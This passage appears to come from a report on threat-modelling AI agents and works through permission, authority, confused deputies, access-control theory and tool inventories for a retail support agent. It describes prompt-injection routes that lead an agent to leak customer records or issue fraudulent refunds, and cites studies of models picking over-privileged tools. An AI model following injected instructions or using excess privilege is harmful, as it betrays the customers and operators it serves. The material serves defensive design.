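STPA can also take a lot of work. If the retailer's analysts treated the agent's six capabilities and three management powers as control actions, they would have 9 × 4 = 36 possible unsafe actions to check. That is fewer than the 49 questions in the STRIDE example, but each real problem needs its own scenarios. If half of the 36 were real problems and each had three possible causes, the analysts would have 54 scenarios to investigate. They also wouldn't know which were most likely, because STPA doesn't produce probabilities.

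### Components and whole systems

In what the UK's NCSC calls component-driven analysis, an analyst of the support agent might take the payment token and ask what would happen if somebody stole it. In system-driven analysis, the analyst would start by asking how the retailer could end up paying refunds it doesn't owe. An inventory is mostly component-driven, and STPA is system-driven. Shostack's approach combines the two, since analysts draw the whole system and then often check it one element at a time.

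In its 2023 guidance update, the NCSC wrote that managing cyber risk effectively requires both perspectives. An NCSC official quoted by Silicon UK said that risk management for cyber security was "simply too complex to be managed using a single method". The NCSC's *Safety v Security Workshop* (2019) had already presented Leveson's work as a way to bring safety and security together.

### Whether this is really a separate starting point

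A list of losses looks much like a list of assets. The *STPA Handbook* defines a loss as involving "something of value to stakeholders", and analysts following its procedure start by asking what stakeholders value. They could turn "customer records" into "loss of customer records" without learning anything. Analysts using NIST's asset-oriented method or OCTAVE Allegro also consider consequences early.

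Starting with losses still makes some difference. People listing what an agent can reach are unlikely to write down "a customer who never receives a refund", because that customer isn't something the agent can reach. A list of losses is also short. Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten, while an inventory may contain thousands of permissions. The retailer could probably list its losses in one meeting, before connecting any tools, and use them to decide which tools the agent should have.

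The control structure resembles a permission graph, a diagram with an arrow from each user or program to whatever it may act on. The analysts couldn't have drawn the refund diagram without knowing which tools the agent has. But a permission graph doesn't normally show what a controller knows when it acts, how old that information is, or who can intervene in time. A control structure also includes people whose authority doesn't depend on a password, and it "does not assume obedience". An arrow from the managers to the agent means they can tell it to stop, but analysts still have to ask whether it would.

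A permission graph built from the agent's actual access can show things that a control structure leaves out. Leveson and Thomas say that a control structure shows the channels for commands and feedback that designers have created or plan to create. At the retailer, analysts who drew only the intended system would miss that web addresses can carry customer data out of the company and that an unrelated credential was left on the agent's machine, because nobody there intended either.

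## Whether a list of permissions shows what an agent can bring about

An accurate list of an agent's permissions can still leave out the most serious thing it could do, because the agent can also act through other programs and people. Supporters of starting with an inventory argue that an agent can do no more harm than its reach allows, but a list of permissions may show only part of that reach.

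### Permission and authority

An agent's authority covers every effect it can cause, directly through its permissions or indirectly through other programs and people. The distinction between permission and authority is central to capability security, an approach in which a program can use a resource only if it holds a reference that identifies the resource and permits its use.

In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference between permission and authority with two users. Alice has permission to read a password file and to send messages to Bob, who doesn't have permission to read the file. If Alice sends Bob copies of the file, he has the authority to read it, although his permissions haven't changed. In a shorter example from Karp (2026), someone has permission only to call a service, but if the service updates a database in response, that person has the authority to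 update the database.

Authority can also be smaller than a permission suggests. The support agent may call the payment service, but if the service refuses any refund without a warehouse scan, the agent can't refund an item that never came back. An analyst who assumes that every program does whatever its permissions allow gets a worst-case answer, which Miller and Shapiro describe as a reliable "no" or a "maybe". To resolve a "maybe", the analyst has to look at what the programs do. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions that separate bounds based on connections alone from bounds that take behaviour into account.

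Miller and Shapiro point out that least privilege could mean two very different things, least permission or least authority. They compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The command "cp" receives two file names and looks them up itself, so it needs access to any file the user might name. The user's command shell can open both files and hand them to "cat", so "cat" needs access to nothing else. An agent that receives a customer number and a credential for the whole database is like "cp". If the harness looked up the record and passed it to the model, the agent wouldn't need the credential.

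Two examples from Anthropic's submission to NIST show how much permission and authority can differ. In one, an agent without email access finds that it can pass on a message by editing the description of a one-to-one calendar invitation. Its permissions would include "edit calendar events" but nothing about sending messages. An analyst could still find this route from an inventory that records who sees each change, as the retailer's inventory does in its column on where effects can go.

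In the other, harder example, an agent barred from the HR system works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. Suppose a budget gives the total pay of a five-person team as $600,000, and offer letters show that four of its members earn $470,000 between them, so the fifth earns $130,000. Anthropic notes that this involves no breach of confidentiality in the technical sense, because the agent had permission to read every document. A diagram of connections wouldn't reveal the problem either, since no data came from the HR system. In Miller and Shapiro's model, access to data is limited by knowledge, so a program that can work out a number has access to it. To find this risk, analysts would have to begin with the loss, "someone learns a colleague's salary", and ask which documents would together reveal it. That favours starting with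 losses, at least for confidential facts that people can infer.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a "nearly true" incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers who used its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, could name a file to receive debugging output. To let the compiler record statistics in its own directory, Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there, including the file that held the company's billing records. A customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

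The customer had no permission to write to that file. A list of the compiler's permissions would have shown that the compiler could write to it, but not that any customer could make it do so. The compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own permission, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given request. Hardy writes that the code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare added the permission.

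Tymshare then let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to have the user hand over a capability for the output file. The compiler would then receive the request and the permission together, and a user who couldn't write to the billing file couldn't hand over a capability for it.

The support agent can become a confused deputy in much the same way. A customer can't read the customer database, but the agent can, and it uses the retailer's credential when it acts on the customer's email. If the database returns only the record of the customer whose ticket is open, the ticket limits the agent's authority, which is close to Hardy's solution. Giving the model two credentials and telling it to choose the right one would be closer to Tymshare's first fix. This would be weaker than limiting the agent by ticket, because a prompt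 injection could change the model's choice, so the harness or the database has to choose instead.

Goel describes a company assistant that lets employees obtain source code they have no permission to open, because the assistant fetches it with the company's credentials. Goel also describes a development agent with even more authority. It runs in an isolated container but can trigger automated workflows that test and deploy software with production credentials. If the agent can also write the workflow's script, the permission "trigger workflow" looks modest but lets it do most of what those credentials allow.

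Each added agent is another deputy that an attacker could misuse. Li and colleagues warn that an attacker could manipulate an agent acting for a user into instructing a more privileged agent to do something the user didn't intend. They also describe "implicit delegation", in which one agent indirectly triggers another's actions without a clear chain of authorisation. The agents may interact only through files in a shared workspace, so a list of each agent's tools might not show that they can influence each other.

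### The access matrix

In these examples the permissions stayed the same, but some agents can change permissions by starting other agents or issuing credentials. An analyst then needs to know both what the agent is permitted to do now and what it could later be permitted to do.

The standard tool for this question is the access matrix, a table with a row for each subject (a user or running program) and a column for each object (such as a file). Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, give an example in which Sam creates two files and shares them with Joe:

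| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

The system also has commands that change the table. If certain rights are present, a command can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. In Sam and Joe's system, for instance, the owner of a file can give anyone the right to read it.

The "safety question" is whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right in a cell that didn't have it before. Taken literally, this makes nearly every useful system unsafe, because Sam can always share his own files. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest first removing trusted subjects such as Sam from the table, then asking whether the right could still spread.

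### Why no general method can answer the safety question

Harrison and colleagues proved that the safety question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system of this kind. Their proof uses the Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and an internal state that changes as it runs. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will reach a chosen final state.

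The proof builds a permission system that imitates any given Turing machine:

1. Each tape cell becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. A subject's rights to itself record the symbol in its cell. The subject under the head also has a right that stands for the machine's current state.
3. Each of the machine's instructions becomes one or two commands. A command checks for a particular state and symbol, then replaces them with the new ones.
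4. When the head moves beyond the last cell in use, a command creates a new subject.

The table below shows one move. The machine is in state q with its head on the second cell. The instruction is to replace X with Y, move left and enter state p.

| Subject | Rights to itself before the move | Rights to itself after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | W | W, p |
| Cell 2 | X, q | Y |
| Cell 3 | Y | Y |
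| Cell 4 | Z, end | Z, end |

The right that stands for the final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always predict whether a right will appear could therefore predict whether any given Turing machine will reach its final state, which no algorithm can do.

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors elsewhere in the 1976 paper. They also questioned its definition of a leak, under which removing a right and then restoring it counts as a leak. They proposed comparing each cell with its contents in the starting table instead, and showed that whether a right can leak remains undecidable under that definition.

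### Systems that analysts can check

The result applies to such systems in general, but the question can be answered for many restricted ones. *Decidability* (2014), a set of slides from a computer security course, lists several of these cases that are not in the original paper.

| Restriction on the system | Can an algorithm always answer? |
|---|---|
| Each command makes only one change | Yes, though probably slowly if the commands can be anything |
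| Nobody can create subjects or objects | Yes, but it may take an impractical amount of time |
| Each command checks only one right, and nobody can destroy anything | Yes |
| Nobody can delete rights or destroy anything, but commands are otherwise free | No |
| Rights move only by the take-grant rules | Yes, quickly |

The take-grant model is the most useful for thinking about agents. It represents a system as a graph in which points are subjects and objects, and arrows between them are labelled with rights. If X has the "take" right to Y, X can copy any of Y's rights. If X has the "grant" right to Y, X can give Y any right that X has. Subjects can also create new points and remove their own rights. Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder proved in 1977 that an algorithm can decide, in time proportional to the size of the graph, whether a subject could ever gain a right.

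Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, restate the conditions for acquiring a right. Somebody must already have the right, and suitable chains of take and grant arrows must connect that holder to whoever wants it. Creating a new object can sometimes open a new route, but the algorithm allows for that. A system that lets new objects be created can therefore still be analysed, depending on how freely its other rules let rights move.

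Bishop and Snyder then extended the analysis from rights to information. In their example, Baker can't read Charlie's file, but Charlie can copy it into a mailbox they share, and Baker can read the copy. A check limited to rights would miss this route, because Baker never gains the right to read the file itself. Their extended algorithm also finds routes like this one, again in time proportional to the size of the graph.

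### What the theory implies for agents

The retailer's analysts can look up what its support agent may do directly in the access matrix. The agent can't issue credentials or create other agents, so its row stays the same unless a person or another program changes it. Determining the agent's authority, meaning what it can bring about, takes more work.

When an agent creates tools or other agents, whether a list of its permissions shows what it can bring about depends on the platform's rules. If those rules let agents create subjects and pass on rights under arbitrary conditions, no general checker can correctly decide for every configuration whether it is safe. A checker that sometimes answers "maybe" could still be useful. Harrison and colleagues stress that their result doesn't rule out proving a particular configuration safe. They also note that any real system limits how many objects it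 can hold, which makes the question decidable in principle but not easy.

A designer can avoid most of the difficulty with a strict rule. Suppose a new agent can receive only permissions that its creator already has, and agents have no other way to gain permissions. Then

permissions of any descendant ⊆ permissions of its creator ⊆ permissions of the first agent

so no descendant can ever have a permission that the first agent lacked, whether there are ten descendants or ten thousand. An analyst can check the first agent's list and stop there, as far as permissions are concerned.

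An analyst can set a limit on what an agent's code could do, even though nobody can predict in general what an arbitrary program will do. If the code runs in a container with no network access, no credentials and one folder of files, the worst it can do directly is misuse that folder and the container's computing power. This kind of limit fails in Goel's workflow because the script runs somewhere else, with other credentials. Analysts therefore need to know where the code will run and who might run it later.

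The safety question helps least with delegation. When a weak agent persuades a stronger one to issue a refund, the money is paid out but no right moves between them, so the access matrix doesn't change. A checker that tests only whether the weak agent can gain the right to issue refunds would report that it can't. For delegation, an analyst needs something like Bishop and Snyder's second analysis, which tracks what passes between subjects.

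### The support agent as a graph

The retailer's analysts can turn their inventory into a graph by drawing arrows for the flow of information:

- From anyone who sends an email, through the shared mailbox, to the agent
- From the customer database to the agent
- From web pages to the agent, and from the agent to web servers through the addresses it requests
- From the agent to tickets, and from tickets to support staff
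- From the agent to the payment service, and from there to customers
- From the agent to outgoing email, and from there to any address

A thief can email the agent an instruction to send back records from a database. The agent reads the email, queries the database and replies with the records. It has permission for every step, yet the records end up with the thief, who has no access to the database.

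Bishop and Snyder's rules give the same result in two steps. The agent writes a message that the thief reads, so the thief can learn whatever the agent passes on. The agent also reads the database, so the thief can learn its contents. The rules assume that everyone on the path cooperates, which Bishop and Snyder call prudent but perhaps not very realistic. The assumption is more plausible for an AI agent, because prompt injection can make the agent cooperate. Bishop and Snyder also suggest counting how many parties would have to cooperate as a rough guide to likelihood. This theft needs only the agent's cooperation, while a route through a ticket that an employee forwards would also need the employee's.

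The graph also shows how many routes there are. Instructions can arrive by email or from a web page. The private data can be customer records or other people's messages in the mailbox. Either kind can leave by email or in a web address. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 routes. If the retailer stopped the agent from sending email, four would remain.

It also shows which controls have to work together. Suppose the email service sends replies only to the customer whose ticket is open. A thief could become that customer by opening a ticket, and the agent could still send the thief the whole database. If the database also returns only that customer's record, the agent can no longer email the thief other customers' records. But the agent can still read every message in the shared mailbox, so it could send the thief other customers' emails. The retailer would also need to limit the agent to messages from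 the open ticket. The inventory contained all the facts behind these conclusions, but in separate rows.

### How quickly combinations grow

Analysts could instead check every combination of capabilities. From n capabilities, the numbers of pairs and triples are

pairs = n(n − 1)/2 and triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6

| Capabilities | Pairs | Triples | Time to check the triples at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
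| 6 | 15 | 20 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 40 | 780 | 9,880 | About 823 hours |

The retailer could check its 20 triples in a morning. For an agent with 40 capabilities, one analyst would need about 20 working weeks, and adding one tool would create another 780 triples. These counts also ignore the order of actions, which can matter. If an agent reads a stranger's email only after sending its last message, the email can't cause it to leak anything in that message. Li and colleagues make the general point that the number of possible chains of action grows as developers add tools and connectors.

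Most combinations of permissions are harmless, so analysts need a way to find the few that matter. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, considers an agent vulnerable if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker can then put an instruction in the content and have the agent send the data. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated such attacks, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of the vulnerabilities, usually by blocking the route for sending data out. People who combine tools from several suppliers don't have a vendor to do that for them.

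The test applies to properties, so it works even when one tool has all three, a case that someone checking only combinations of tools would miss. Willison's example is a GitHub connector. It could read public issues that an attacker might have written, read private code, and publish that code through a pull request (a proposed change to a project).

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a single session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, has access to sensitive systems or private data, and changes something or communicates externally. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, an agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

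The two tests look alike but give different results for the support agent. The table assumes that tickets stay inside the company.

| Capability | Properties in Willison's test | Properties in Meta's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read the shared mailbox | Private data, untrusted content | Untrustworthy input, sensitive access |
| Read the customer database | Private data | Sensitive access |
| Write support tickets | None | Change or communication |
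| Issue refunds | None | Sensitive access, change or communication |
| Send email | A way out | Change or communication |
| Fetch web pages | Untrusted content, a way out | Untrustworthy input, change or communication |

Under Willison's test, three of the 15 pairs are dangerous by themselves: the mailbox with email, the mailbox with web pages, and the database with web pages. Meta's rule adds the mailbox with tickets, the mailbox with refunds, and web pages with refunds. The added pairs allow refund fraud and the poisoned tickets that an attacker could use as false memories. Willison's test wasn't meant to find those attacks, because it concerns data theft, and a fraudulent refund needn't reveal any data. Meta's rule is better for an agent that handles money.

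Both tests save a lot of work. Labelling 40 capabilities with three properties takes 120 judgements, while checking every combination of three capabilities would take 9,880. But passing either test doesn't make an agent safe. A diagram of Meta's rule in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels every overlap of two properties "Safe". That is too strong, because an agent that reads no untrusted content can still misunderstand its owner and delete the wrong emails. Meta itself promises only that the rule avoids the most serious consequences of prompt injection.

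Applying the rule to one session at a time leaves another gap. In one session, the support agent could read a malicious web page and summarise it in a ticket, without opening the mailbox, the customer database or the payment service. That session takes in untrustworthy input and makes a change, but has no sensitive access. In the next session, it could read the ticket and issue a refund. If the harness treats the ticket as trusted because the agent wrote it, both sessions appear to follow the rule. To prevent this, the harness would have to mark the ticket as untrusted and keep that mark in later sessions.

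### Automated flow analysis

Software can also search for dangerous routes through an agent's tools. Developers record what data each tool brings in, how sensitive and trustworthy that data is, and where the tool can send data. The software then looks for a path from a private source to an outside destination, or from untrusted content to an action such as issuing a refund. It can search 40 tools almost instantly.

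The language model makes the search's results less precise. In ordinary software, an analyst can often show that a particular input never affects a particular output. But anything in a language model's input might affect anything it produces, so a cautious search has to assume that it does. For any agent that reads private data and can send email, the result would always be that the agent might leak the data. The results can be more useful only if software outside the model labels the data and blocks some transfers. Doshi and colleagues' rules for the calendar agent work this way, but their search covered only sequences up to a fixed number of steps, so it doesn't rule out a leak that takes more.

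Flow analysis has trouble with the salary example too. Software can follow a label such as "salary" from the HR system, but the agent never read anything with that label. Someone would have to realise that the budget and the offer letters were sensitive when combined and label them accordingly.

### Lists and graphs

John Lambert, a security specialist at Microsoft, summed up the objection to inventories in 2015: "Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs." A defender may rank a support mailbox as a minor asset, while an attacker sees it as a route to the customer database. Hardy's billing file and Goel's workflow are examples, as is the retailer's inventory, where the danger came from rows that looked harmless on their own.

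Defenders of inventories can reply that nobody can draw the graph without the list. Every arrow in the support agent's graph came from a row in the inventory, and if a row is missing, so is every route through it. The analysts also needed to know who can put text into each source and who can see each result. An inventory with columns for those two facts contains almost the whole graph, and software can draw the rest. OpenAI similarly advises modelling the separate components first, because that is easier than modelling a broad system, and tracing the path from untrusted content to a consequential action.

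The reply is persuasive about the order of steps in the analysis, but accepting it means giving up the claim that a list of permissions by itself limits the possible harm.

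## Whether the inventory can be completed and kept current

The retailer's analysts calculated that one agent with one payment token could cost the company at most $120,000 in refunds overnight. If the developers have forgotten a test copy with its own live token, and the payment service applies the cap of 50 refunds an hour to each token separately, the maximum is $240,000. Critics of inventories say that some row is always missing, and one missing row can make the calculated maximum badly wrong even if every other row is correct.

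### How entries go missing

The simplest reason for an incomplete inventory is that nobody registered the agent. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, treat unregistered agents as a new kind of shadow IT, technology that employees use without the IT department's approval. An employee can write an agent in a few dozen lines of code, so there may be no installed product for inventory software to find. The agent runs with the employee's privileges and may leave behind scripts, scheduled jobs and connections to other tools, some of which are agents themselves. Canale and Soulis argue that unlisted software will grow exponentially if these multiply faster than the organisation retires them, though they haven't measured either rate.

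An agent may also inherit access that someone granted for another purpose. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined 62 apps that connect to Google accounts through OAuth, a standard way to give an app access without sharing a password. Most requested permission to read and write all of a user's data of a given type, although their descriptions suggested that they needed only a small part of it. An agent that takes over such an app's token also gets this excess access. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) cites research showing that tool servers commonly reuse a stored authorisation regardless of who is calling. If the support manager had once authorised such a server, the support agent might act with the manager's access.

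Tools can change after approval. Many agents reach their tools through programs called MCP servers, which use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. According to *ETDI* (2025), the software that connects an agent to a server typically doesn't recheck a tool's full definition after the user approves the tool. In the paper's example, an approved tool called "Daily Wallpaper v1.0" keeps its name and version number but starts searching the user's documents for financial files and uploading them.

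An agent can start sub-agents during a task, and these may finish before the next inventory review, so the inventory may never include them. *AIP* (2026) points out that when one agent delegates to another, which then calls a tool, OAuth checks the final call but keeps no record of the chain of authorisation behind it.

Memory can carry access from one task into the next. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents, including Claude Cowork, which works with files on a user's computer. A new Cowork session started without earlier permissions, but an old session kept its permissions if the user reopened it from the app's history. Similarly, if the support agent had copied a customer's address into a ticket, it could still read the address after the retailer cut off its access to the customer database.

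### How fast tools change

In August 2026 the official MCP registry listed 21,643 servers. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. About 51% had changed their description, software packages or network address. About 41% had made at least one "silent" change, in which the identifiers stayed the same but the meaning or destination changed. Many silent changes were probably harmless, since rewriting a description counts as one. More seriously, 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a customer's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

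Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and included servers with only one version. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed. If the support agent's six capabilities came from six randomly chosen servers, the chance that at least one entry would change within 30 days would be

1 − (1 − 0.119)^6 ≈ 53%

The most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of changes, and three quarters of servers never changed. But rechecking only that 5% would have caught about 27% of the previously listed servers that changed next, and none of the new ones. Bharti recommends periodic sweeps of the whole registry, as well as rechecking a description whenever its hash changes. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if anyone edits the text.

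Both studies probably miss the changes that matter most, because the registry doesn't record tool definitions. A server could add a "delete customer" tool without changing anything that Kraishan or Bharti measured.

### What the tools can do

Even an up-to-date list of tool names may not show much about what the tools can reach. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, scanned the source code of 2,562 MCP applications. They found network code in 1,438 of them (56%) and code that uses system functions, such as starting other programs, in 1,237 (48%). Many tools need these functions to do their job, so the figures don't measure how many are dangerous. But MCP servers often run on the user's own machine with little isolation, so a tool can reach much more than its description suggests.

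Agents are increasingly using tools that are harder to describe. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, classified 177,436 public MCP tools. Tools that change something, such as a file or a bank balance, rose from 27% of usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated usage from downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever called the tool. General-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer drove the increase. Listing such a tool in an inventory as "controls a web browser" is accurate but almost useless, because the agent can reach any website where the browser is logged in.

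Inventories also collect entries that should no longer be there. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) gathered 17,630 listings from six MCP marketplaces, and only 8,401 were valid projects.

### Agents use more privilege than they need

Unneeded permissions matter more because agents sometimes use them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models on tasks that a low-privilege tool could handle, with more privileged tools also available. Most models still used an over-privileged tool in a noticeable share of cases. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%. All else equal, the models used more privileged tools more often after a less privileged one had failed.

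Telling a model how powerful each tool is can help it avoid high-risk tools. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), privilege labels raised the share of scenarios that models completed without a high-risk tool by up to 32.4 percentage points. Irrelevant labels in the same format didn't have this effect. An accurate inventory could therefore directly improve an agent's behaviour if the harness included the inventory's privilege ratings in the tool descriptions.

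These results also complicate the common practice of trimming an agent's permissions to those it has recently used. If an agent uses more permissions than it needs, its log will make the excess look necessary. *OverAct* (2026), a benchmark of 720 test episodes, avoids this problem by comparing the tools an agent calls with the minimum the task requires. A retailer could do the same for a sample of tickets, but somebody would have to work out the minimum for each ticket.

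### How many organisations can list their agents

The best official evidence is about a simpler kind of inventory, federal agencies' lists of their AI uses. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) checked 20 agencies' inventories for fiscal year 2022 and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. Two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided weren't AI. According to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*, the Small Business Administration published no inventory for 2021 to 2024, although the law required one. If agencies struggle to list their AI uses, companies will probably find it harder to list every permission of every agent.

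Industry surveys deal with agents directly, but companies that sell solutions to the problem funded two of the main ones. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 285 IT and security professionals in late 2025 with funding from the identity company Strata. It reports that 21% of organisations kept a real-time registry of their agents, 32% kept records that weren't real-time, 32% planned a registry within a year, 8% had none and 9% were unsure. It also reports that 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system everywhere.

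The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reports another survey, conducted in January 2026 with 418 professionals and financed by Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents. Of the respondents, 68% believed they had good visibility of their agents, yet 82% had in the past year found at least one they didn't know about. These answers conflict less than they seem to, because finding an unknown agent can also be a sign that discovery works. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, which suggests that many old credentials remain active.

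*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a similar gap. In a survey of 1,100 decision-makers, 84% said they could see how AI accessed their data and systems, but only 49% could audit every action an agent took. The article includes comments from an executive at the security company Illumio.

*Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) reports the most extreme figure, a claim by the security company CrowdStrike that one large customer had approved 300 agents but found 18,000. CrowdStrike announced this while launching a product for finding agents, and the total depends heavily on what counts as an agent. None of these surveys used a random sample or checked the answers, but their results are consistent with the official evidence that complete lists are rare.

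### Looking for unlisted agents

Defenders of inventories reply that organisations can search for missing entries. Canale and Soulis built a program that scans Windows computers every hour. It looks for software in contact with a known AI service, then checks for other signs, such as whether that software runs commands or the computer holds agent configuration files. An ordinary installer also connects to a remote service and runs commands, so behaviour alone isn't enough to identify an agent. In a small test with 12 artificial agents on one workstation, two rules based only on behaviour wrongly flagged every harmless program designed to act like an agent. Their program flagged none of these and found each agent in most runs.

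The program detected an intermittently active agent in only about one scan in three. If the scans were independent, eight hourly scans would find such an agent with a probability of about 96%, or 1 − (2/3)^8. But an agent that ran only once, for a few minutes, could easily go undetected, and the program doesn't scan for agents hosted in the cloud. Even when a scan finds an agent, it doesn't show everything the agent can reach.

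The retailer could instead ask the payment service for every active token and then find each token's owner. This would reveal the forgotten test copy, but not an agent that uses an employee's login, because the agent's actions would appear under the employee's name.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, so a company can quickly check whether its software contains one with a known flaw. The list might show that an agent includes a browser library, but not whether the agent can send email without approval. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes an additional file that records an agent's tools, permissions, memory, credentials, approval steps, logs and delegation to other agents. Software can compare two versions of the file and report what changed.

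Dutta and Moharir described 13 open-source agents in this format and then made 33 changes to the files, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step. Their software correctly identified all 33. The test shows that the comparison works when someone records the change, but not that anyone would record it. If a tool's remote operator quietly changed it, the file would stay the same.

Generating the file automatically would help. *AgentFlow* (2026) does this by analysing an agent's source code to find which agents can call which tools and which tools can use which resources. A retailer that bought its agent may not have the source code, and would then need the supplier to provide the file. Suppliers had no agreed format to follow in April, when *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) noted that the agent bill of materials was not yet a ratified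 standard.

### Registries that refuse what they don't list

An organisation can also make the list binding. OpenAI recommends a registry of approved capabilities together with a gateway, a program that every tool call has to pass through. The gateway looks up the tool and the agent in the registry and refuses the call if that combination isn't there. This is called default deny. For every call that passes through the gateway,

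tools the agent can use ⊆ tools on the list

If a developer at the retailer connects a parcel-tracking tool, an ordinary inventory will be wrong until someone notices. A default-deny registry blocks the tool until someone approves it. A missing entry then makes the developer complain instead of creating an unknown risk, so people have a reason to keep the list complete.

To deal with tools that change, the registry can store a hash of each approved definition, and the gateway can refuse any tool whose definition no longer matches. *ETDI* proposes that suppliers also sign their definitions, so that nobody else can issue a new one in their name. Neither method detects a remote operator who keeps the definition but changes what the tool does. *ProbeID* (2026) tests for this by sending a tool the same requests at different times and comparing the answers. In an experiment with tools that turned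 malicious after approval, these checks reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. The method has trouble with tools whose answers should change, such as a weather tool whose report of current conditions differed completely from the original every time.

The rule covers only calls that go through the gateway. An employee's unregistered agent could still call the payment service directly with the employee's login, unless the service accepts requests only from the gateway. A registry also can't make a vague entry precise. If it lists "control a web browser", the agent may do anything with the browser unless another control restricts which websites it can use.

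The main drawback is delay. If an organisation used 40 MCP servers that changed at the rate Bharti measured, and its gateway blocked a server after any change to its entry until staff reviewed it, they would have about five servers to review every 30 days. If each review took two days, the servers would lose about ten of their combined 1,200 days of service. The total is small, but if one of the blocked servers ran the refund tool, customers would wait two days for refunds. Blocking servers only when their descriptions changed would cut the reviews to between one and two a month, but the gateway would miss a server's move to a new host.

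OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push people towards less governed alternatives, which would put more agents outside the inventory. Few organisations seem willing to accept these drawbacks. In the survey that Token Security paid for, only 11% automatically blocked an agent that exceeded its scope. In the survey Zorz reports, most respondents agreed that limiting AI's access mattered more than predicting every threat, but only a quarter named explicit permissions as one of their two main controls. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara said that organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, but rarely reach that point.

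### Credentials for a single task

A permanent token keeps working after everyone has forgotten it. OpenAI advises organisations to create, for each task, a token that identifies the agent, the person or system that started the task, and the task's purpose. The agent's software exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that works only for a particular resource and action. For the support agent, the retailer could issue a credential that allows one refund on one order and expires after ten minutes.

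The forgotten test copy would then hold nothing useful, as long as the service that issues credentials refused to give it new ones. That service's log would also provide part of the inventory, because it would list every permission an agent had received, including those for sub-agents if each sub-agent had to request its own.

Expiry doesn't erase what an agent has already read and saved. Stopping a task may not cancel a credential that another service has already received, so OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its access as separate steps. Many organisations are also not close to adopting expiring credentials. In the survey that Strata paid for, 44% used or planned to use static API keys, which keep working until someone replaces them.

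### Asking at the time of use

Agents can ask for access as phone apps do, either at installation or each time they need it. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains why neither method suits agents well. Asking at installation assumes that people know in advance what access will be needed, but an agent often works out what it needs during the task. Asking each time produces so many requests that people tend to approve more than they should.

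Wu and colleagues trained a system to predict people's answers, using choices that 205 participants made in imaginary scenarios. It was right 85.1% of the time. If a task needed five independent decisions, it would get all five right only about 45% of the time (0.851^5), which is too low for decisions about sending money or private data.

Commercial products tend either to ask the user for permission often or to let another AI model decide. Michael and Roesner found that Claude's "Needs approval" setting sometimes let a model approve an action, such as creating an email draft, without telling the user. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no way to set permissions for that browser. They tested the products in May and June 2026, and the companies may have changed them since. Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found that only six clearly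 let users change or revoke a permission later.

Requesting permission at the time of use would help the retailer during the day, when a manager could approve unusual refunds. Nobody is available overnight, so the agent would have to leave those refunds until morning.

### Whether the other starting points escape the problem

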